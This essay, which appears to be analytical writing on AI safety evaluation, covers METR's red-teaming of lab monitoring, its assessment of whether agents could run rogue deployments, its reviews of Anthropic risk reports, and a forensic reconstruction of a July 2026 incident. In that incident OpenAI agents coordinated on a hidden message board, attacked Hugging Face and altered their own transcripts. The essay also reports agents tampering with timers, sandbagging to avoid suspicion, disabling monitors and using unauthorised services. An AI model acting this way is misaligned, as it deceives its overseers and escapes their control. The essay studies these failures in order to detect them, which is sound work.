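A red-team finding describes a system at a particular time. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. METR says the exercise did not establish how much the expanded system covers. The summer estimate of 75% to 94% therefore can't be used to check OpenAI's statement in November that it monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Monitoring can also get worse after a test, for instance if a team starts using a new internal tool and nobody connects it to the monitor.

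On 16 November, OpenAI announced work with four outside organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said it had preliminarily agreed with METR on another assessment of its monitor (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR also plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

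The second of these projects could fill a gap that the summer exercise left. Finding a fault shows that an agent could have exploited it, but doesn't show whether any agent did. For at least one of the faults at OpenAI, the testers' access was too limited to check.

Testers also can't tell from a list of the faults they found how many are left. A long list might mean that they found nearly everything, or that the system has so many faults that anyone who looks will find some. Rein suspected that Anthropic's monitoring still had at least 5 to 20 basic faults that agents could find. This rough guess is useful as an expert's opinion, but he had no way to count the remaining faults.

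Two testers who search separately can roughly estimate how many faults they both missed. If each finds ten faults and five are the same, the overlap suggests about twenty in total, including five that neither found. But this assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Some are surely harder, and both testers will tend to miss those, so the true number is probably higher.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the next model may be much better at exploiting faults than the current one. Rein tested the judgement of Anthropic's agents by asking them to tell 16 good ideas for subverting the company's controls from 16 bad ones. The best score was 59%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, while a human researcher in the field got about 90% on a sample of 12 questions. With so few questions and only one human, the exact gap doesn't mean much, but it is fair to conclude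 that the agents of early March were poor at this.

This was much more reassuring about those agents than about the monitoring. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence came from the agents' ignorance of how the system worked. He expected that misaligned agents could get away with critical exploits if they always had the full details. A later model might learn those details from the code it works on, or be better at guessing them, and the monitoring could then become less safe even if nobody changed it.

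Models have already changed a good deal since Rein's exercise, which involved agents from around the time of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, METR had published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This makes it harder to tell when an old red-team result is no longer a useful guide.

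OpenAI ran into this problem in the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, which the company let a limited number of staff use. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the agent's whole course of action before letting staff use the model again. A red-teamer who had tested the earlier monitoring might have reported its faults accurately and still not have anticipated these failures, because they came from a kind of model the company had not used before.

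## From test results to a judgement about loss of control

A fault in a company's monitoring is dangerous only if an agent could exploit it and would try to. An evaluator judging the risk of losing control therefore has to combine red-teaming results with evidence about what the company's agents can do and tend to do. METR attempted this in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

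### What the four companies supplied

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. It also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report about all four once the companies had agreed which non-public facts it could include.

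METR could test the models itself, but by then only Anthropic had let a METR tester work inside the company. For the other three companies, METR relied largely on their own accounts of their safeguards. Its claims about what agents could do are therefore better supported than its claims about whether those three companies would have caught the agents.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions that agents could carry out, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. Evidence of all three would not show that agents had taken such actions, and METR's conclusion is only about what they could have done.

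METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), "small" might mean enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. The episode says that models "have" the means, motive and opportunity, which is a stronger claim than METR's "plausibly had".

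The argument has four premises:

- Agents could do the technical work of starting other agents on the company's computers.
- Agents sometimes did things they knew their users did not want, and extra computing power could help them finish a task.
- Agents had wide permissions and the monitoring had gaps, so an attempt could succeed.
- Keeping a deployment going against determined staff would take planning and stealth that the agents did not have.

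The alarming half of METR's conclusion requires the first three premises to all be true, while the reassuring half depends only on the last, that agents plan poorly. That premise could stop being true, because the companies are working hard to make their agents better planners.

### Whether cheating shows a motive

METR based its case for motive mostly on agents misbehaving in real use and in ordinary capability tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to tests of a model's propensity to misbehave, presumably because a model may act differently when a situation looks artificial.

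METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and participating companies shared two anonymously. It scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The most severe cases approached but did not reach what a minimal rogue deployment would have required.

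We cannot use these numbers to work out how often agents misbehave or which company has the worst agents, because METR could include only cases that somebody had described. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic published more detail, so the difference probably doesn't mean that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

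Cheating was common when tasks were hard. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating and listed only the most interesting. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, an agent was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead. In another, an agent that had obtained the answer key deliberately submitted a less accurate answer, reasoning that a perfect score might make people suspicious.

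An agent that cheats on tasks could move towards rogue deployment by acquiring extra computing power. 80,000 Hours explains that training rewards a model whenever it appears to have solved a problem, even if it cheated without anyone noticing. Agents often have limited computing power, and one that ran short could finish more tasks by getting more from elsewhere. Something like this happened on a small scale in an evaluation where Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. The agent noted that the scoring checked only its output, then found someone online offering a different model for free and used that instead.

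However, cheating on a task is quite different from trying to escape human control. An agent that tampers with a timer is trying to get a good result on that task, and its behaviour gives no sign of a longer-term plan. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) treats cheating and related failures as only weak evidence that a model has some misaligned goals, and not as strong evidence that it has coherent ones, which it would pursue consistently across situations. METR also said in June that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

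So the evidence of cheating supports fairly well the idea that an agent might start an unauthorised process to help with the task at hand. It gives little support to the idea that the agent would want the process to outlast the task. Later events fit the narrower motive. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

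An agent with a narrow motive can still do serious damage, because monitoring can get in the way of its task. None of METR's 44 cases involved an agent taking effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of its monitoring system. METR's observation may have been accurate for its cases, but five months later it was no longer safe to rely on.

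### Whether test scores show real ability

For evidence on means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered what the companies told it about how they used agents.

The results were very uneven. Agents did best where they could check their own progress with little effort. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and they completed versions that would take a person weeks. Agents did much worse at strategic judgement, at stealth and at anticipating what an adversary would do. In a trial that 80,000 Hours mentions, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing over four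 runs.

Test scores can overstate an agent's ability. An agent gets credit for work it didn't do if the evaluator misses its cheating, and METR found that some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks were cheats. Tasks that can be scored clearly are also easier than most real work. But the claim that agents could start a small deployment doesn't depend much on the exact scores, because starting a process on a company's servers is the kind of routine engineering that internal agents already did.

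The claim that they could not sustain one is easier to doubt, because tests may understate ability. In its March review, METR said Anthropic had limited evidence about whether the model could conceal its reasoning, because the company had not used strong methods such as fine-tuning to bring the ability out. The same problem could affect METR's own finding that agents were poor at stealth.

Even an accurate finding that agents are weak may soon be out of date. Suppose that keeping a deployment hidden takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any step exposes it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). If its reliability rises to 99%, it will succeed in about 82%. These numbers are invented, and a real agent could recover from some mistakes, but a steady improvement in reliability can make a plan that usually fails likely to succeed. METR expected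 rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### Whether an attempt could succeed

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

Its main reason for optimism was that the models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Their design gave them no other way to reason through long series of steps, so a monitor that read the chain of thought would probably see a complicated plan. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training might have made the text look clear without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

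A model may not write out a plan that needs only a few steps. METR's March review mentions preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring when their written reasoning was turned off. This limits the argument about long chains of reasoning to harmful plans that are hard to work out.

METR's tester at Anthropic got past monitors with modest effort. That result probably overstates the opportunity an agent would have had, because no monitor was reading the tester's notes while he planned. METR thinks monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read those notes. An agent has to plan in a transcript, so the company has a better chance of catching it if a monitor reads that transcript. In parts of the company that monitoring doesn't cover, an agent would be nearly as free to plan as the tester was.

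### When finding nothing counts as evidence

METR includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its grounds for both means and motive. This is reasonable in principle, because if agents could easily take over a company's servers, somebody would probably have seen signs of it by now. The strength of the inference depends on how likely a search would have been to find something.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's agents have done something seriously harmful, then searches the records and finds nothing. If the search would find such harm nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would find it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 7%, so the evaluator has learned little.

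Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to know which of these situations applies. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents of unauthorised access, which it disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

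The fourth incident happened in January, so it was already in Anthropic's records, unrecognised, when METR carried out its assessment in February and March. METR had warned that there might be much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught.

Anthropic then ran a far wider search of about 481 million transcripts, using a first pass to pick out 9.2 million for closer review. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, partly because the known cases served as a test of the method. But the first pass looked for signs of internet access, so the result is weak evidence about anything an agent might have done entirely within the company's own network.

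### Caveats in METR's report

METR says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the companies in the report may have had less alarming results than is typical of the industry.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it accepted the removal of some supporting detail. It stands by those conclusions. The lack of comparison is probably the largest drawback for readers, because loss of control at a single company could be a disaster however careful the others were, and a joint statement about four companies does not identify the weakest.

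### Reviewing a company's own argument

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question and gathered evidence to answer it. When METR reviews a company's risk report, the company has already chosen the question and written the argument, and METR checks whether the argument holds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, most of which would fit under METR's headings. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. But it rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its models being well behaved, whereas METR's reassurance about early 2026 came from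 the agents' lack of skill.

#### March 2026: sabotage

METR's March review covers Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report examined eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR had the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and results from its own tests. It graded each claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed.

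METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had used the same phrase about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its 2025 pilot, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it had seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

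In response to METR's private questions, Anthropic said that its experiment on the model's ability to carry out a secret side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

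METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside the report, and Anthropic could not have had it before releasing the model.

#### May 2026: automated research

The next review dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, could automate research and development (R&D) and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to reveal the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

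METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and still given the most reassuring answer. One table asked about capabilities that the company did not expect to see within three months, and METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate the model's abilities. Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

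METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even so, following up on only the worrying answers can only make the overall result more reassuring.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk assessment but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR relied instead on its own test results and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report, so its review is not an endorsement of the assessment itself.

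METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research that people still directed, and the faster progress could bring many of the same dangers. By the autumn, this kind of speed-up had become the main question.

#### October and November 2026: the August report

In its next report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

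METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, examined the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. The reviewers could therefore judge Anthropic's reasoning but had little way to check the facts behind it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the outcome: METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. That agreement deserves less weight than METR's agreement in March, which came after METR had asked detailed questions and run its own tests.

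METR's November review of the section on automated research drew on far more non-public evidence. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The threshold appears to be the one for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's July policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It has two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to be. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, and not from more computing power or other inputs.

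Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its companion assessment, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty. The threshold of two is near the middle of this range, so the estimate supports saying that it was "plausibly crossed", but not much more. The comparison is also inexact, because AI may already have been helping with research during the earlier period. If so, progress has sped up by more than the estimate suggests, relative to a time before AI contributed much.

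Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see its unredacted version, thinks the company has already met it. The two views differ by a few months at most, but that could matter a good deal because the threshold exists to give warning.

### Assessing a company periodically

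A test before release examines one model at one moment and informs one decision. The Frontier Risk Report instead examined companies over a fixed month, whether or not they were about to release anything, and METR designed it to be repeatable. The METR progress report calls this approach much more promising for misalignment than assessing single models at release.

The case for it follows from METR's three headings. Tests of a model can provide evidence about means and, less reliably, about motive. Opportunity depends on the permissions the company gives its agents, how much of their activity it monitors and whether anyone acts on the alerts. All of these can change while the model stays the same. A review that waits for release also misses the period of internal deployment, and it never happens for a model the company doesn't release.

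Unreleased models also lack a history of public use, which METR relied on as evidence in both March and May. It was reassured that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without serious trouble. When only employees can use a model, an evaluator has to learn more from the company's internal records to reach the same confidence.

Periodic assessments can easily miss a sudden change, such as the arrival of a much more capable internal model. METR's report described the companies as they were two months before it came out, and METR only tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The agents' attack on Hugging Face took place in July, between that report and the planned repeat.

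A periodic assessment also isn't tied to any decision. When a test before release goes badly, the obvious response is to delay the release. But if METR had found in March that agents could sustain a large rogue deployment, nothing in the arrangement would have obliged a company to restrict its agents.

The two approaches can be combined. A company could have regular assessments, plus an extra one whenever it was about to give its staff a substantially more capable model or its agents much wider permissions. Anthropic's August report already describes an internal review that takes place before the company deploys a model to its own staff. An outside evaluator who took part in that review would examine the model while Anthropic could still decide to hold it back.

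## Reconstructing what AI agents did in an incident

After an incident, evaluators have to establish what particular agents did, in what order and, if possible, why. Most of the methods come from digital forensics, the decades-old practice of recovering and interpreting evidence from computers.

### Ordinary digital forensics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, by Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, is still a standard reference. It divides an investigation into collecting data, examining it for relevant material, analysing that material and reporting the results.

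Suppose someone breaks into a company's server. The investigators should copy the server's disks before anyone repairs the machine, because repairs can overwrite traces of the intruder. They then compute a hash of each copy, a short string of characters that will almost certainly be different if it is recomputed after any change to the copy. They also keep a chain-of-custody record of who held each copy and when, so that another investigator or a court can see who could have altered it.

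A matching hash shows only that the copy has not changed since the investigators made it. If the intruder deleted part of a log before the copy was made, the hash will still match. Investigators therefore check the log against records that the intruder could not reach, such as those of a firewall on another machine. They combine the records into a timeline, correcting for differences between the machines' clocks. If one machine's clock is five minutes slow, the intruder may seem to have copied a file before logging in.

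### What changes when the intruder is an agent

An AI agent's transcript may state the purpose of its actions, which investigators usually have to infer when the intruder is human. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is strong evidence that the agent knew the attack was unauthorized, which no server log could have shown. The chain of thought may still be incomplete, and some passages in this case were too terse for the investigators to understand.

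Agents may also alter their own records. Human intruders delete logs too, but an agent's transcript is often the main evidence of what it did and why. An agent that takes control of the computer it is working on may be able to change part of that evidence. It may want to do so for reasons other than hiding from people, such as getting a better score.

Identifying the culprit is also harder. Habits may give away a person who uses three accounts, but they can't distinguish between a thousand copies of one model, which all share the same habits. However, a developer normally keeps transcripts of its agents' runs, which provide far more evidence than a company has about a burglar. The hard part is finding the relevant transcripts and working out how many are missing.

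### The July 2026 incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit flaws in software. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents at once, intending to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board on an internal software service. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which grew rapidly on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

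Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject these answers, so they put most of their effort into trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

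### The evidence that METR and Redwood received

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their agreed scope covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later.

The investigators began with the message board, working from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July and gave to them. The relevant part of the software service held about 20 million files and folders. Around 1.2 million of these had names that began with the prefix agents used for messages, but most were fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, of which about 63,000 were individual messages.

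Searching by prefix would have missed any agent that ignored the convention, so the investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries. They concluded that these did not look like intentional messages. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the software service. The estimate was consistent with what the investigators had seen, though they did not check it carefully. Their transcript searches suggested that agents sent only a small minority of relevant messages through outside services.

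Wijk and colleagues had much less evidence from before 7 July. Agents had used an earlier board in June. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software service after finding that agents had compromised the old one. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from the earlier board and only one transcript from before the move. They had to rely on OpenAI's statement that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

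Their other main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. Because nobody could read that much in six days, they delegated most of the reading to analysis agents. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The answers about the data were probably more valuable, because an investigator can check an account of the agents' behaviour against the transcripts but can't tell from the transcripts how they were chosen.

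OpenAI held all this evidence, although its own agents had carried out the attack. It said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had to take this largely on trust. A developer could make such a claim easier to check by depositing hashes of its transcripts with an outside party as its agents run. An outsider could then confirm that nobody had edited the transcripts after the hashes were deposited, although an agent could still corrupt an entry before the developer recorded it.

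The investigators' own records were imperfect too. They admit that they lost track of which agent produced one of the passages they quote, and no longer remember some of the searches from their first visit. They added several anecdotes after leaving the building, when they could no longer check them against the transcripts. These lapses are understandable in a rushed investigation and don't affect the main findings, but forensic examiners ordinarily keep notes so that someone else can repeat their work.

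### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

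They learned on the second visit that OpenAI had collected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the board. This is a sensible way for a security team to find attackers quickly, but the results don't show how many relevant transcripts the search missed.

OpenAI had chosen the set for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. To test it, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed these to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some matches that its search had missed, OpenAI estimated that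 the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had at first preferred to use the existing data, because collecting everything the investigators wanted would have taken much longer. After the investigators' second draft warned that this data contained only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had come into contact with the board during the incident. Many were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

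The new transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a phase in some large project, was part of the names of two agents. One had founded the board. The other had inherited its work and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. After the second visit, the investigators had still been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but now they could follow individual projects from one agent to the next. They also found that some agents had succeeded in altering entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

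The wider selection also let them count the agents that had not joined the attack. They found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Nobody could have worked this out from the first set, which had only about 285 transcripts.

Even the larger set contains only agents that came into contact with the board, so it can't show whether the tens of thousands of others would have behaved the same way if they had found it. OpenAI had all the runs and could compare agents that used the board with agents that did not. It reports that agents were more likely to participate when it let them think for longer.

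### Estimating how much is missing

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. A sample of this size gives only a rough answer.

Suppose an investigator draws 100 messages at random and cannot trace two of them. The best single estimate is that 2% of all messages are untraceable, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 7%. Shares much outside this range are hard to believe because they would rarely produce such a sample. If the share were 7%, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer untraceable messages only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.24%, a sample would contain two or more about as rarely. For 63,000 messages, the range is about 150 to 4,400 untraceable messages.

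A larger sample would narrow the range. If the investigator drew 1,000 messages and could not trace 20, the best estimate would still be 2%, but the range would be about 1.2% to 3.1%.

In the real test, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent in their transcripts, or to a script one had written, without finding the exact moment. They could not match the last message. By the same method, one failure in 100 means that agents outside those transcripts wrote between 0.03% and 5.4% of the messages. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. This is probably right, but the sample alone does not quite justify that much confidence.

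The investigators had a transcript from nearly every agent, but some of the transcripts were incomplete. Seven of the 100 sampled messages had no matching action in the records, which suggests that between 3% and 14% of such actions are missing. Some transcripts stopped too early. Others had gaps because an agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its record. In one such case, an agent found messages that it had written but had no record of sending. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that these resets lost 3% to 4% of activity, which is consistent with the sample.

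Tracing also helped the investigators establish which agent had written a message. Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages between them, a tiny fraction of the total. For unsigned messages, the investigators could identify the writer by finding the message in an agent's transcript, whatever name it was posted under. They found that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

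The investigators drew the test's sample from the board itself, so the test can reveal a message whose writer is missing, but not one that an agent deleted before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained administrator access to the software service, and the investigators had no transcripts from that day. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, since the agents had little reason to, but could not rule it out.

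### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these timestamps within the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not tell which of two agents had made a discovery first, or how quickly others had followed.

As a substitute, they used moments when the real time happened to appear in an agent's transcript, for instance because the agent had run a command to get the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If the transcript showed 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would place step 130 at 14:15. The method goes wrong when one step takes much longer than the rest. If the agent spent 25 of those 30 minutes at step 110, waiting for a program to finish, step 130 happened at about 14:27.

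To check the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and so most tests had a close neighbour. Errors could be far larger where known times were sparse, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

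OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the investigators believed an agent had seen the time, and their times were right to within seconds. They had estimated the times of the other ten, which fell between such moments, and were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but the exact times came from OpenAI's systems rather than the transcripts, so they could have exposed a mistake that the investigators' own tests shared.

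The timeline is therefore accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within a few hours, but it is less reliable for the order of events that happened close together. For example, at least three agents seem to have altered their records before the agent whose method later spread on the board, but the investigators say inaccurate times could explain this. They also dismissed one apparent case of tampering dated before the board existed, because they thought they had probably misdated it.

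### Records that agents had altered

The investigators found clear evidence of altered entries in 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering always concerned fooling the scorer. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering. Earlier searches with looser criteria had given a figure of around 50%.

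The investigators know that 96 is too low, because their search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. They can correct the count if they know what share of altered transcripts the search catches. If it catches 80%, the true number is 96 / 0.8 = 120, and the search missed 24. If it catches only half, the true number is 192, or about 15% of the transcripts rather than the 7% the search found.

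Nobody measured the search's catch rate in this case. People could estimate it by closely reading a random sample of transcripts and counting how many of the altered ones the search had flagged. But if about 9% of transcripts are altered, a sample of 100 will contain only around nine. If the search had caught seven of those nine, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%, and the total number of altered transcripts could be from about 100 to 240. A useful estimate would require reading several hundred transcripts, each perhaps millions of tokens long.

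The calculation also assumes that the search produced no false positives and was as good at catching subtle alterations as obvious ones. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because a successful alteration looks genuine. Wijk and colleagues argue that they would have expected to see some cases between the crude tests they found and tampering that leaves no trace, because the gap between the two is wide. This is reasonable if their search could have detected such cases.

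The chain of thought was very useful here because an agent might falsify the record of an action and then write about having done so a few lines later. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer that read their transcripts would presumably have read that too. A dedicated search found no evidence of agents planning to manipulate it. Investigators can't count on future models being as open, since they might be more careful about what they write.

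### Comparing the three accounts

There are three main accounts of the attack. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and it correctly described the intruder as an autonomous agent system, but it did not know which model was responsible. It published a fuller timeline in late July, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the timeline was 23 pages long.

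The other two accounts appeared together on 26 August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in the one by METR and Redwood. She noted that OpenAI's report included neither code nor the prompt its researchers had given the agents, whereas Hugging Face's had specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

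| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own systems, transcripts and training runs | More than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder | The message board, about 1,300 transcripts and nine interviews |
| Period | April to late July | 9 to 13 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Best placed to show | Earlier warning signs, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems | What the agents reached at Hugging Face | How the agents coordinated, and the reasons they gave |
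| Could not see directly | Hugging Face's internal records | The agents' reasoning | OpenAI's infrastructure data, and events after 13 July |

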